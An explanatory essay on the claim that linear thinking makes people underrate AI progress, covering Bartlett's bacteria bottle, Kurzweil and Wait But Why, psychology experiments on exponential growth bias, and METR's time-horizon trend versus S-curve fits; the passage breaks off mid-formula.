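# "Humans don't understand exponentials": the claim that linear thinking makes people underrate AI progress

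## Where the saying comes from and what it claims

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to advance quickly often say "humans don't understand exponentials" to explain why others expect less. In their view, doubters assume that AI will advance about as much in the next few years as it did in the last few, and so miss that progress is speeding up. The idea is older than the current AI boom. A physicist worried about population growth gave it its best-known wording, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil applied it to technology, and a 2015 blog essay illustrated it.

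The saying joins three claims:

- (a) People extend recent change in a straight line.
- (b) AI capability grows exponentially.
- (c) People therefore underrate what is coming.

Claim (c) depends on both (a) and (b). If AI improves at a steady pace or slows down, a straight-line forecast won't be too low and may even be too high. If people judge growth well enough, their doubts about AI must have another cause. Even if (a) and (b) are both true, a particular doubter may have reasons unrelated to growth curves. So an experiment on compound interest is evidence only about (a), and a chart of AI test results only about (b).

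### Linear and exponential growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every equal period. It grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in every equal period, as savings are at compound interest. Its rate of change, dN/dt, is then proportional to its current amount, N. If its doubling time is T, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) over a time t. A linear extrapolation is a forecast that adds the same amount in every future period.

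| Period | Linear (add 1) | Exponential (double) | Exponential series as a power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 6.0 |

The two series are equal at periods 0 and 1, so an observer cannot tell them apart from those periods alone. By period 10 the exponential series is about 93 times as large as the linear one. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by roughly a thousand, a rule of thumb that the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski recommends in *Exponentially counterintuitive*.

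Another shortcut, the rule of 70, estimates a doubling time by dividing 70 by the growth rate in percent. *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, a set of course notes from the College of Charleston, gives the example of a population that grows by 2 percent a year and doubles in about 35 years. The rule works because, for small rates, the doubling time is close to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the rate. Kucharski prefers 72 because more numbers divide it evenly. The rule is inaccurate at the growth rates people report for AI. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by about 228 percent a year, but dividing 70 by 228 gives a doubling time of less than four months, so it is safer to quote the doubling time itself for AI.

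Exponential growth is easiest to see on a logarithmic scale, a chart axis on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. In the last column of the table, every doubling adds the same 0.3, so the series plots as a straight line. The AI chart that people cite most often in this argument comes from METR, a research group that tests AI models. It plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) describes the graph as remarkable mainly because its vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means a fixed doubling time. METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months then, and by November 2026 it was reporting about 3.6 months.

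People who accuse others of linear thinking are often extending a straight line themselves, but on a logarithmic scale. Both groups extrapolate, one assuming that growth adds a constant amount in each period and the other that it multiplies by a constant factor.

### Bartlett's bottle

Albert Bartlett, a physicist at the University of Colorado in Boulder, opened his lecture *Arithmetic, Population and Energy* with the claim that "our inability to understand the exponential function" is the "greatest shortcoming of the human race". In the 1960s he had watched Boulder grow so fast that he could see the damage within a few years. When a society of pre-medical students asked him for a talk in September 1969, he prepared notes on steady growth and doubling times. Bartlett recalls in *Exponential Recollections* that nobody invited him to repeat the talk in 1972 and he thought it had run its course,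 but he eventually gave it more than 1,700 times.

His best-known illustration is a bottle of bacteria, which Boing Boing's *The bacteria-in-a-bottle thought experiment* (2026) retold. One bacterium goes into the bottle at 11:00, the number doubles every minute, and the bottle is full at noon. It is half full at 11:59, not at 11:30 as one might guess, because one more doubling fills it. The share halves for each minute before that, so at 11:55, after 55 of the 60 minutes, the bacteria fill only a thirty-second of the bottle, and about 97 percent of it is still empty.

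Bartlett then asked his listeners when an average bacterium would first notice that space was running out. The blog Energy Policy (2014) gives the answer as 11:52 or later; at 11:52 the bottle is 0.4 percent full. He also asked how much time the bacteria would gain if they found three more bottles. They would gain two minutes, filling all four bottles at 12:02, because four times the space allows only two more doublings. A thousand bottles would last until about 12:10.

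Bartlett's main point was that the bottle is finite. He had read that the United States had coal for 500 years "at present rates of consumption", but when he worked out how long it would last if consumption kept growing, his calculator showed 46 years. He did not believe the result and redid the sum by hand. A stock worth 500 years of today's use does last about 46 years if use grows by roughly 8 percent a year. The 500-year figure was a linear extrapolation, and Bartlett drew a general law from the correction, that growth in population or resource consumption cannot go on. His opponents were optimists about technology. When the economist Julian Simon wrote that people had the knowledge and resources to keep growing for seven billion years, Bartlett replied with an article subtitled "The New Flat Earth Society", arguing that only a flat earth could be infinite.

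Bartlett wanted audiences to see that growth must stop, whereas AI enthusiasts use his sentence to show how far it will go. They keep the observer at 11:55, who sees that the level is low and fails to ask how fast it is doubling, but they tend to leave out noon, when the bottle is full. An enthusiast can fairly reply that a limit may exist and still be a long way off. The bottle example can't settle that, because it assumes everyone knows the size of the bottle.

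Bartlett's evidence that people fail to understand exponentials came from giving lectures, and it is more mixed than his opening line suggests. A banker asked him whether this was the same arithmetic as compound interest. Told that it was, he replied, "I knew this applied to dollars; I didn't know it applied to people." The banker could do the calculation but had not realised that it applied to population. A retired professor of economics objected that the whole talk was "Malthus all over again", yet agreed at once that growth cannot last forever. He understood exponentials but thought growth had to continue for now, to help the poor. In *Physics Today*, Bartlett (2004) granted that most educated people know populations cannot grow forever.

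### Kurzweil's two views of progress

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) applied the point about arithmetic to forecasting. He argued that most long-range forecasts of technology fall far short because forecasters hold an "intuitive linear" view of progress when the record supports a "historical exponential" one. They assume that today's pace will last. His mathematical explanation was that a short enough piece of an exponential curve looks straight. If the pace of progress doubles every decade, as he believes, it rises by only about 7 percent a year, which is easy to miss. He also gave a psychological explanation, that people get used to each new pace and recent experience dominates their memories.

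He uses the early internet to show how growth can go unnoticed. The public didn't notice when it quadrupled in two years of the 1980s, from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes, but everyone noticed a decade later when it grew at the same rate from 20 million to 80 million.

Kurzweil also told of a Nobel laureate who dismissed worries about self-replicating nanomachines because they were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that the work would take a hundred years at today's pace, but replied that it would take 25 because the pace doubles every decade. That figure is correct if each decade runs from the start at the pace it reaches by its end. That gives 20 years' worth of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and another 40 in half of the third. If the pace rises smoothly, the answer is about 30 years. His claim that the 21st century will see some 20,000 years of progress shrinks in the same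 way to about 15,000. The difference hardly matters to his argument, but nobody has a way to measure "years of progress". He did have measurements for computing. He plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy across 49 machines and found that the doubling time fell from three years in the early 20th century to one year by 2001. Extending this from computing to technology in general is a much bigger step, and the part of his argument about AI depends on it.

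Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, repeated the contrast and added a graph of a linear and an exponential trend. The vertical axis is labeled "Technology Capability" and has numbers but no unit. The graph marks a "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and Kurzweil placed the present near it. An exponential curve has no such point. Where it seems to bend depends on the choice of axes, and on a logarithmic scale the knee disappears.

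The book also shows that an exponential thinker can predict progress too early. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years people would have drugs that let them eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil cited this as an example of linear thinking and predicted such drugs within five to ten years, but none had arrived after ten.

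### Urban's stick figure

The picture most closely tied to the saying comes from Tim Urban, who writes and draws the blog Wait But Why. Urban (2015) opened *The AI Revolution*, published on 22 January of that year, with a graph of human progress against time. A stick figure stands at the foot of an almost vertical rise, and Wait But Why's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015) asks, "What does it feel like to stand here?" A second drawing removes everything ahead of the figure, because on a time graph "you can't see what's to your right". This leaves a gentle slope that feels normal to stand on. By the time the essay's second part appeared, the first had 22,000 shares on social media, according to *The AI Revolution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum whose writer expected the essay to become the "go-to popular introduction to AI risk".

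The drawing explains why progress need not feel fast just before it speeds up. It is not evidence that progress will speed up, because the part of the curve to the right of the figure is what is in dispute, and anyone in 1900 could have drawn the same figure at the foot of the same curve.

Urban argues for the curve from history, using a joking measure he calls a "Die Progress Unit", which is the time it takes the world to change so much that a visitor from the start would die of shock at the end. In his text, which Gizmodo Australia republished, a man from 1750 comes to 2015 and the shock may kill him. To do the same to somebody else, he would have to fetch a person from about 12,000 BC, because a visitor from 1500 would find 1750 interesting and survive. The hunter-gatherer would have to go back more than 100,000 years. The units shrink from over 100,000 years to about 12,000 and then to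 a couple of centuries, and Urban suggests that the next might take a couple of decades if Kurzweil is right. The example vividly conveys that change has sped up over the very long run, which few people would deny, but it can't establish a doubling time because it relies on an imagined level of shock rather than a measurement.

Urban then gives reasons why readers resist such forecasts, the first being that "it's most intuitive for us to think linearly". Someone thinking this way may expect the next 30 years to bring as much progress as the last 30 did. A cleverer person projects the current rate forward but, according to Urban, still underestimates progress. If the pace doubles every decade, as Kurzweil assumes, the last 30 years brought about 13 years' worth of progress at today's pace. The next 30 would bring 30 years' worth if the current rate held, and about 100 if the doubling continued.

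Urban also thought recent history misleads, partly because small pieces of a curve look straight and partly because progress comes in S-curves, which rise almost exponentially, slow, and level off at a ceiling. He took the idea from Kurzweil, who held that each method grows until it exhausts its potential and a new one takes over. So when critics answer the saying with "it's really an S-curve", they are making a point that its best-known popular version already included. Urban thought that 1995 to 2007 had been a growth spurt and 2008 to 2015 had been flatter, and he guessed that another spurt might be coming. For AI, that was a good guess. But the scheme is hard to test, because a fast stretch counts as confirmation and a slow one can be explained as the pause before the next S-curve, so only a very long slowdown could count against it.

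His remaining reason is that experience makes people "stubborn old men about the future", who treat whatever contradicts that experience as naive. That may well be true, but it is a failure of imagination that would apply just as much to a sudden invention as to steady doubling.

When Urban turns to AI, the exponential he gives figures for is in hardware. He writes that $1,000 bought a trillionth of the human brain's computing power in 1985, a billionth in 1995, a millionth in 2005 and a thousandth in 2015, which put it on course to match the brain by 2025. He adds that computing power does not make a machine intelligent. In software, he expected single insights to change the rate of progress overnight, which is a forecast of sudden jumps and does not depend on an exponential.

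### The saying in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, people who used the saying could cite better data, because METR and others were publishing measurements of what AI models could do. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher who worked on the game-playing systems AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, used two such evaluations in a blog post to argue against claims that AI progress was slowing, and made predictions for specific dates. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reports his central comparison. Schrittwieser wrote that in early 2020 anyone who extended the trend in Covid-19 cases could see a pandemic coming, while politicians and journalists still treated it as remote or local. He thought commentators on AI were making the same mistake.

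Other writers use the same comparison. In *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, the blogger benthams recalls press reports that the virus had infected only 300 people outside China and that alarm was therefore premature. The blogger credits members of the effective altruism movement with getting it right because they looked at the trend. The blogger then calculates that if the length of task AI models can handle doubles twice a year, it will grow a millionfold in a decade. This arithmetic, shown in the bottom row of the table above, is correct, but the conclusion depends on whether task length really does double that often for ten years.

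Covid is a good example of people mistaking a low level for a low risk, but a weaker guide to how long a trend will last. Epidemiologists had reason to expect exponential growth at the start, because each infected person infects others and new cases are proportional to existing ones. They had equally good reason to expect it to end, as people changed their behaviour and the virus ran short of people to infect. Extending the doublings of March 2020 for a year would have given more cases than there are people in the world. The comparison also uses a case in which the people extending the curve turned out to be right. Kucharski's advice to write predictions down and compare them with what happens is useful here, since people who failed to imagine the growth are also inclined to forget that they failed.

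Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, gave the saying an evolutionary explanation in *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time*, published in *MIT Technology Review* on 8 April 2026. "We evolved for a linear world," wrote Suleyman (2026). His example is that a person who walks for two hours covers twice the distance of one hour, and he argues that this intuition served people well on the savannah but fails with AI. The walk illustrates linear growth but is not evidence about how minds work. His figures are more solid. He writes that since 2010 the training of frontier models has gone from about 10^14 arithmetic operations to over 10^26, a trillionfold increase. That is about 40 doublings in 16 years, or about one every five months. Suleyman calls the quantity "training data", but operations measure computation. Computation is an input to a model, and its growth doesn't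 by itself show how much capability has grown, which is the subject of claim (b).

People also use the saying to explain why others doubt forecasts of AI progress. *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, a think-tank post from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the repeated underestimation of AI as "exponential blindness" and gives as an "amusing" example a preprint in which University of Pennsylvania researchers questioned METR's forecast. But those researchers presumably knew that the forecast was exponential. Like the economist in Bartlett's audience, they may be wrong about how long the growth will last, which is a different mistake from not understanding exponential growth.

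## What experiments show about how people judge exponential growth

Psychologists have tested claim (a), that people extend recent change in a straight line, since the 1970s. They found that people underestimate how large a compounding quantity will become, often by a factor of ten or more, a tendency called exponential growth bias. But many answers are higher than a straight line would give, and a few are lower. The error also often shrinks when the experimenter words the question differently.

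### Continuing a series of numbers

Most later work cites *Misperception of exponential growth*, which Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published in 1975. They showed people a rising series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to estimate its value some years later by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives the example of an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index should reach 22,026. Someone who kept adding the last difference, 93, would get 613. In the 1975 experiments it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct answer.

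Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted a simple model to these errors. If the true series grows by a factor of e^b each year, people answer as if it grew by αe^(βb), where β is the share of the exponent they take into account and α is a general willingness to give large numbers. For most participants, β was about 0.20 with numbers and only 0.04 with graphs. In the example b is 1, so someone with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 would multiply by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72 and end at about 400, less than a straight line would give. If α is 1.1, the estimate rises to about 650, slightly above the straight-line answer.

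A typical participant's forecast therefore fell near the straight line, although the model implies that these people correctly multiplied but used too small a factor. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, thought the best evidence for this came from people who forecast year by year, because they applied the same factor at every step.

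Timmers and Wagenaar found further evidence using series that shrank. They gave 35 students in Utrecht 30 seconds for each series and told them not to use formulas. The example in reverse runs 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403 and reaches 3 five years later. A straight line through the last two numbers would fall below zero within a year. The students' guesses fell too slowly, so they can't have been extending a line. They also did much better than people given rising series. The median student took account of more than half the exponent, and the best quarter answered about correctly. Timmers and Wagenaar suggest that people immediately find the right range of answers for a falling series because the numbers can't go below zero and the large ones come first.

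Wagenaar and Timmers found that people underestimated growth more when they saw more numbers from the same series. They showed 128 psychology students in Leiden growth from 3 to 148 as three, five or seven numbers. The correct continuation was about 8,100. The curves they fitted to the answers put the typical estimate at roughly 780 with three numbers, 440 with five and 320 with seven. They attributed this to people judging growth from the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when more numbers cover the same growth. They had seen the same effect when they showed growth without numbers, including in experiments on duckweed spreading across a pond.

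In *Perception of inflation*, Jones (1984) disputed this model, arguing that people's estimates follow a polynomial, a curve built from powers of time such as its square or cube, and that this fits inflation data better. The Leiden results count against the simplest version of that idea, because fitting a polynomial to more points should give higher forecasts, but forecasts fell when people saw more points. The simplest version still fits the results for the group that saw three numbers. Under both models, people notice that the series curves upward but underestimate its growth.

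Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls a seminal early study of how people extrapolate exponential growth "seriously flawed", although researchers cite it more and more. The fitted values of α and β are best treated as rough. The finding that people underestimate exponential growth is better supported, since other researchers have found it with money, diseases and graphs.

### Savings and debt

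Economists became interested in the mistake because it loses people money when interest compounds. In 2009, Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman defined exponential growth bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively" (quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a review of the research). They found that more biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after accounting for many other differences between them. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, extend the argument to slow reactions to pandemics and climate change.

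Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff turned the definition into a scale in 2016. Their parameter, also called α but unrelated to Wagenaar's, runs from 0 for a person who counts only simple interest to 1 for one who compounds correctly. At a constant interest rate i over T years, a person believes that each dollar will grow to

(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT.

At 10 percent compound interest, $100 grows to $1,745 in 30 years. A person who ignores compounding entirely (α = 0) expects $400, the original $100 plus $10 a year in interest. A person with α = 0.5 expects about $582, only a third of the right answer, so even partial neglect of compounding leads to a large underestimate over a long period. People who neglect compounding find that both their debts and their savings grow faster than they planned for, so they have to keep revising their plans.

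Levy and Tasoff paid participants for accurate answers and estimated that about a third of a representative US sample was at 0, the straight-line end of the scale. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), McKenzie and Liersch found that a majority expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years. So some people do think strictly linearly, and for long-term saving this may be the usual mistake. One possible reason is that regular savers pay in the same amount each month, so their deposits add up in a straight line and the interest is easy to forget. The number-series experiments have no similar feature that would encourage linear answers.

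### Covid-19

During the pandemic, psychologists could study how people judged exponential growth that they were already following. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days. In one study, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. On average, they underestimated the growth over that time by 45.7 percent. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

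Lammers and colleagues describe these averaged guesses as practically linear. This is weaker evidence for straight-line thinking than it sounds, because over five days a straight line accounts for about 98 percent of the variation even in a quantity that doubles exactly every three days. The task also tested how closely people had followed the news. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which may reflect what people had heard as much as how they think about curves.

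The other two studies tried to correct the bias. In one, some participants read three sentences saying that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases kept doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upward more but were still too low. In the other, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Those who worked it out in five steps of three days gave final estimates 2.7 times as high as those who guessed in one go. In both studies, the corrected group also favoured social distancing more.

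Earlier work had found the bias very hard to reduce, but the researchers had expected people to accept correction more readily about a threat that affected them so directly. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the experiment in November 2020 with German students, a group they thought least likely to show the bias. After eight months of pandemic news, the bias was about as strong as before, and simple instruction again reduced it.

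### Growth rates and doubling times

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, compared two ways of describing the same epidemic. Participants estimated how many cases there would be after 30 days, starting from 974. One group read a daily growth rate and the other a doubling time. Both groups also estimated how many cases a country would avoid by slowing the spread. Between 102 and 116 people answered each version. The straight-line column below, added for comparison, assumes that the first period's increase repeats in every later period.

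| Question | Correct answer | Straight-line answer | Median estimate | Share biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases at 9% growth a day | 12,923 | 3,600 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Cases when doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 4,600 | 15,000 | 41% |
| Cases at 26% growth a day | 999,253 | 8,600 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Cases when doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 10,700 | 256,000 | 67% |
| Cases avoided by slowing from 26% to 9% | 986,330 | 5,000 | 8,600 | 94% |
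| Cases avoided by slowing from 3 to 8 days | 984,271 | 6,100 | 82,000 | 87% |

Every median estimate is above the straight-line answer, but most are far below the correct one. When told that cases grow by 26 percent a day, the median person answered as if they grew by about 9.5 percent. When told instead that cases double every three days, the median person estimated 256,000, which is 17 times as high. That is 1,000 doubled eight times. The correct number of doublings is ten, so people may have understood the process well enough but lost count.

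Doubling times help because hardly anyone can multiply by 1.26 thirty times in their head, but most people can double a number ten times. Kucharski recommends the same trick: if cases go from 500 to 1,000 in a week, 8,000 looks far away until one notices that it is only three more doublings. Some of what the experiments measure as bias must therefore be difficulty with arithmetic. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) studied arithmetic and conceptual problems together and asked people what they would pay for help with the arithmetic. The amounts people offered were almost unrelated to how much the help would have improved their answers, so they did not seem to know where their errors came from.

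Asking about time helps even more. In an earlier paper, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele asked some participants how much time slower spread would gain, instead of how many cases it would avoid, and the median answer was correct. Decades earlier, Timmers and Wagenaar found that students judged a shrinking series more accurately when asked when it would reach a given level than when asked what level it would reach. In exponential growth, a modest error about time corresponds to a large error about size. If cases double every three days, someone who is wrong by nine days about the date will be wrong by a factor of eight about the number of cases.

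The participants also knew about the bias. Of those who estimated case numbers, 83 percent of the growth-rate group and 91 percent of the doubling-time group thought that other people would answer too low. Most of these participants already believed that humans don't understand exponentials, but many of them then answered too low themselves.

### Reading exponential graphs

Arguments about AI progress usually involve charts, so it matters how people read them. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to continue linear and exponential trends in scatterplots, either by pointing or by giving a number. People continued the linear trends accurately but underestimated the exponential ones when the points were noisy. The researchers could explain this by assuming that people sometimes mistake a noisy exponential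 for a quadratic curve, which grows with the square of time. A quadratic soon falls behind an exponential. After ten periods, the square is 100, while doubling from 1 each period gives 1,024. Mathematical knowledge and a logarithmic scale both reduced the error.

Other studies have found similar effects of a graph's scale. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants each judged 20 graphs of an epidemic. They underestimated most when the axis was linear and the epidemic was further along, while some forecasts from logarithmic axes were close to the correct value.

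But people also misread logarithmic charts. In the experiments behind *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), they often took the small marks on a logarithmic axis to be evenly spaced amounts. They were much better at describing graphs with a linear axis, answering around 90 percent of those questions correctly, but about 40 percent of them went wrong when comparing how two curves would grow. On one forecasting question, the wrong answers were too low with the linear axis and too high with the logarithmic one. A short lesson reduced the difficulties with both axes. METR's chart of AI time horizons has a logarithmic axis, so a reader who misjudges it could as easily overestimate future progress as underestimate it.

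### Expecting a trend to weaken

In all of these experiments, an answer counts as wrong if it falls below an exponential that never slows. In 2013, Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers questioned whether the habit behind such answers is a defect. They studied trend damping, people's tendency to expect a trend to weaken when they forecast from a series. Trend damping makes forecasts too low for rising series and too high for falling ones, and Timmers and Wagenaar had found both errors.

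Harvey and Reimers found that when trends were shallow or already slowing, people expected more change than the series implied. This counts against the explanation that people start from the last number they saw and don't move far enough from it, which would make them understate every trend. Participants also drifted towards the average of the other series in the experiment, but the pattern of errors remained among people who saw only one series. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people bring an idea of how trends usually behave, learned from an environment where steep growth tends not to last. On this account, the intuition is a fairly good guide to most things that grow, rather than a relic of having evolved for a linear world, as Mustafa Suleyman claims.

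The damping account doesn't justify every error. A bank with a fixed rate pays the same rate in year 40 as in year 1, and a saver who expects it to fall will end up short of money. Wagenaar and Timmers also told participants to assume that nothing would slow the growth. But the damping account does make the Covid-19 results harder to interpret. Lammers and colleagues asked for the number of cases 15 days ahead, and continued doubling would have meant a 32-fold rise. US cases were growing more slowly than that by early April, so a person who guessed low because lockdowns were starting may have forecast better than someone who had learned to keep doubling. Schonger and Sele themselves note that growth usually runs into limits and that a logistic curve may describe it better over the long run.

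### From the laboratory to AI

The difficulty of judging compounding by eye carries over to AI. Someone who thinks about AI occasionally, and goes by how much better this year's chatbot seems than last year's, is in a similar position to the participants who guessed in 20 or 30 seconds. If AI really is improving exponentially, that person may well expect too little progress. If the Leiden result holds outside the laboratory, following every small release could make this underestimate worse, since each step looks minor.

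The experiments differ from the dispute about AI because participants were either told the growth rate or shown a series that followed it, and the experimenter knew the answer. A person forecasting AI has to work out what to measure, whether it has grown exponentially so far and how long that will continue. The people who argue about METR's chart also have the aids that helped participants most: a stated doubling time, a logarithmic axis and unlimited time with a calculator. Exponential growth bias is therefore less likely to mislead them.

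## Whether AI progress is exponential, and why an S-curve looks the same early on

METR's chart of time horizons is the best evidence for the claim that AI capability grows exponentially. On METR's tasks, most of them in software, the time horizon has grown at least exponentially since 2019. Critics answer that the chart may show the start of an S-curve, or that hours of human work are the wrong unit for capability.

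### How METR measures time horizons

METR gives skilled people and AI models the same self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next steps. Each model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

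p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task of length t, β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half.

A model's horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person does in two hours. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

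Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, plotted the logarithm of each leading model's 50 percent horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The doubling time was about seven months, which implies a little over ten doublings, or a roughly 1,250-fold rise, between GPT-2 in February 2019 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Horizons at 80 percent success were about five times shorter but followed a similar trend, so they trailed the 50 percent horizons by about 16 months.

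Growth has since sped up. In January, METR (2026) remeasured many of the models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at about 3.6 months (about 110 days), with public models reaching time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Because the tasks had changed, the difference from 89 days is poor evidence of a slowdown. The doubling time has shortened since 2019, so the horizon has grown faster than exponentially.

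The trend is more certain than the horizons. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. At a seven-month doubling time, it shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about eight months. An error that grows with difficulty would matter more. If METR hired better people for harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth would look slower than it is.

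A bigger limitation is that METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually check. In METR's earlier work, models did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. The November update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations the models designed clearly useful. The research group Epoch AI found the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reports far shorter horizons for real work inside AI companies.

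Growth can be equally fast from a lower level, and METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, starting from different levels. So claim (b) has good support for well-specified tasks with checkable answers, but much less for work that depends on judgment.

### The start of an S-curve

The logistic curve, the standard S-curve, has the formula

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when f is half of L. Long before t₀, the exponential term under the line is much larger than 1, and f(t) is nearly L·e^(k(t − t₀)). That is an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of about 0.69/k. Once the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, this matching exponential is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − p), and the growth rate has fallen from k to k(1 − p). The table applies this to a curve whose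 early doubling time is seven months.

| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential is higher by | Doubling time at the current growth rate | Growth left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 7.1 months | 100-fold |
| 10% | 11% | 7.8 months | 10-fold |
| 25% | 33% | 9.3 months | 4-fold |
| 50% | 100% | 14 months | 2-fold |

Measurement error easily hides gaps of this size. In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, which is about half the estimate to more than double it. We couldn't tell from that one result whether progress was exponential or following an S-curve already halfway to its ceiling. Results from many models narrow the uncertainty, but the early doubling time also has to be estimated from the data. If the data bend slightly, the fitted exponential will have a slightly longer doubling time, which hides part of the bend.

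There would also be little warning of a slowdown. On a logistic curve, going from 10 to 50 percent of the ceiling takes about 3.2 of the early doubling times (ln 9/ln 2). That is 22 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and less than a year if it doubles every 3.6 months.

Early data can't determine the height of the ceiling, L, because L and the inflection time, t₀, affect the early curve only through the product L·e^(−kt₀). A ceiling ten times as high gives almost the same early curve if the inflection point comes 3.3 doubling times later. METR rejects a logistic fit partly because it has seen no sign of slowing, but the early part of an S-curve would show none either. METR's stronger reason is that small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

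Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, raised the S-curve objection against Kurzweil in the early 2000s. Modis had compiled a list of milestones in the history of the universe, life and humanity, which Kurzweil used as evidence of accelerating change. Modis thought that a logistic curve described the same history and that the pace of change was already near its peak. Both readings were possible because an S-curve looks exponential early on, and because people can differ widely over what counts as a milestone.

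### An attempt to find the ceiling

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), the University of Pennsylvania paper that questioned METR's forecast, fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fit put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint. The leading models released just before and after that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the fit implies a ceiling of little more than three hours.

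The result depends on how they measured error. They minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises the squared error in its logarithm. If a curve is 10 percent too low for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 173 minutes, the error is about 17 minutes and its square is about 300. If it is also 10 percent too low for the original GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes, the error is about half a minute and its square is about 0.3. The newer model therefore counts about a thousand times as much in the fit, and GPT-2 hardly counts.

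The newest models therefore have the most influence on the fit. Between February and November 2025, the leading horizon rose from 56 to 173 minutes in steps that look fairly even when plotted in minutes, like the middle of an S-curve. On a logarithmic scale, the same rise is 1.6 doublings in nine months, faster than the seven-month trend. METR's intervals run from about half to about double the estimate for both GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, so the uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon, and the logarithmic scale is the better choice here.

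Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation of why growth might have looked exponential. In their second model, the horizon is

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r),

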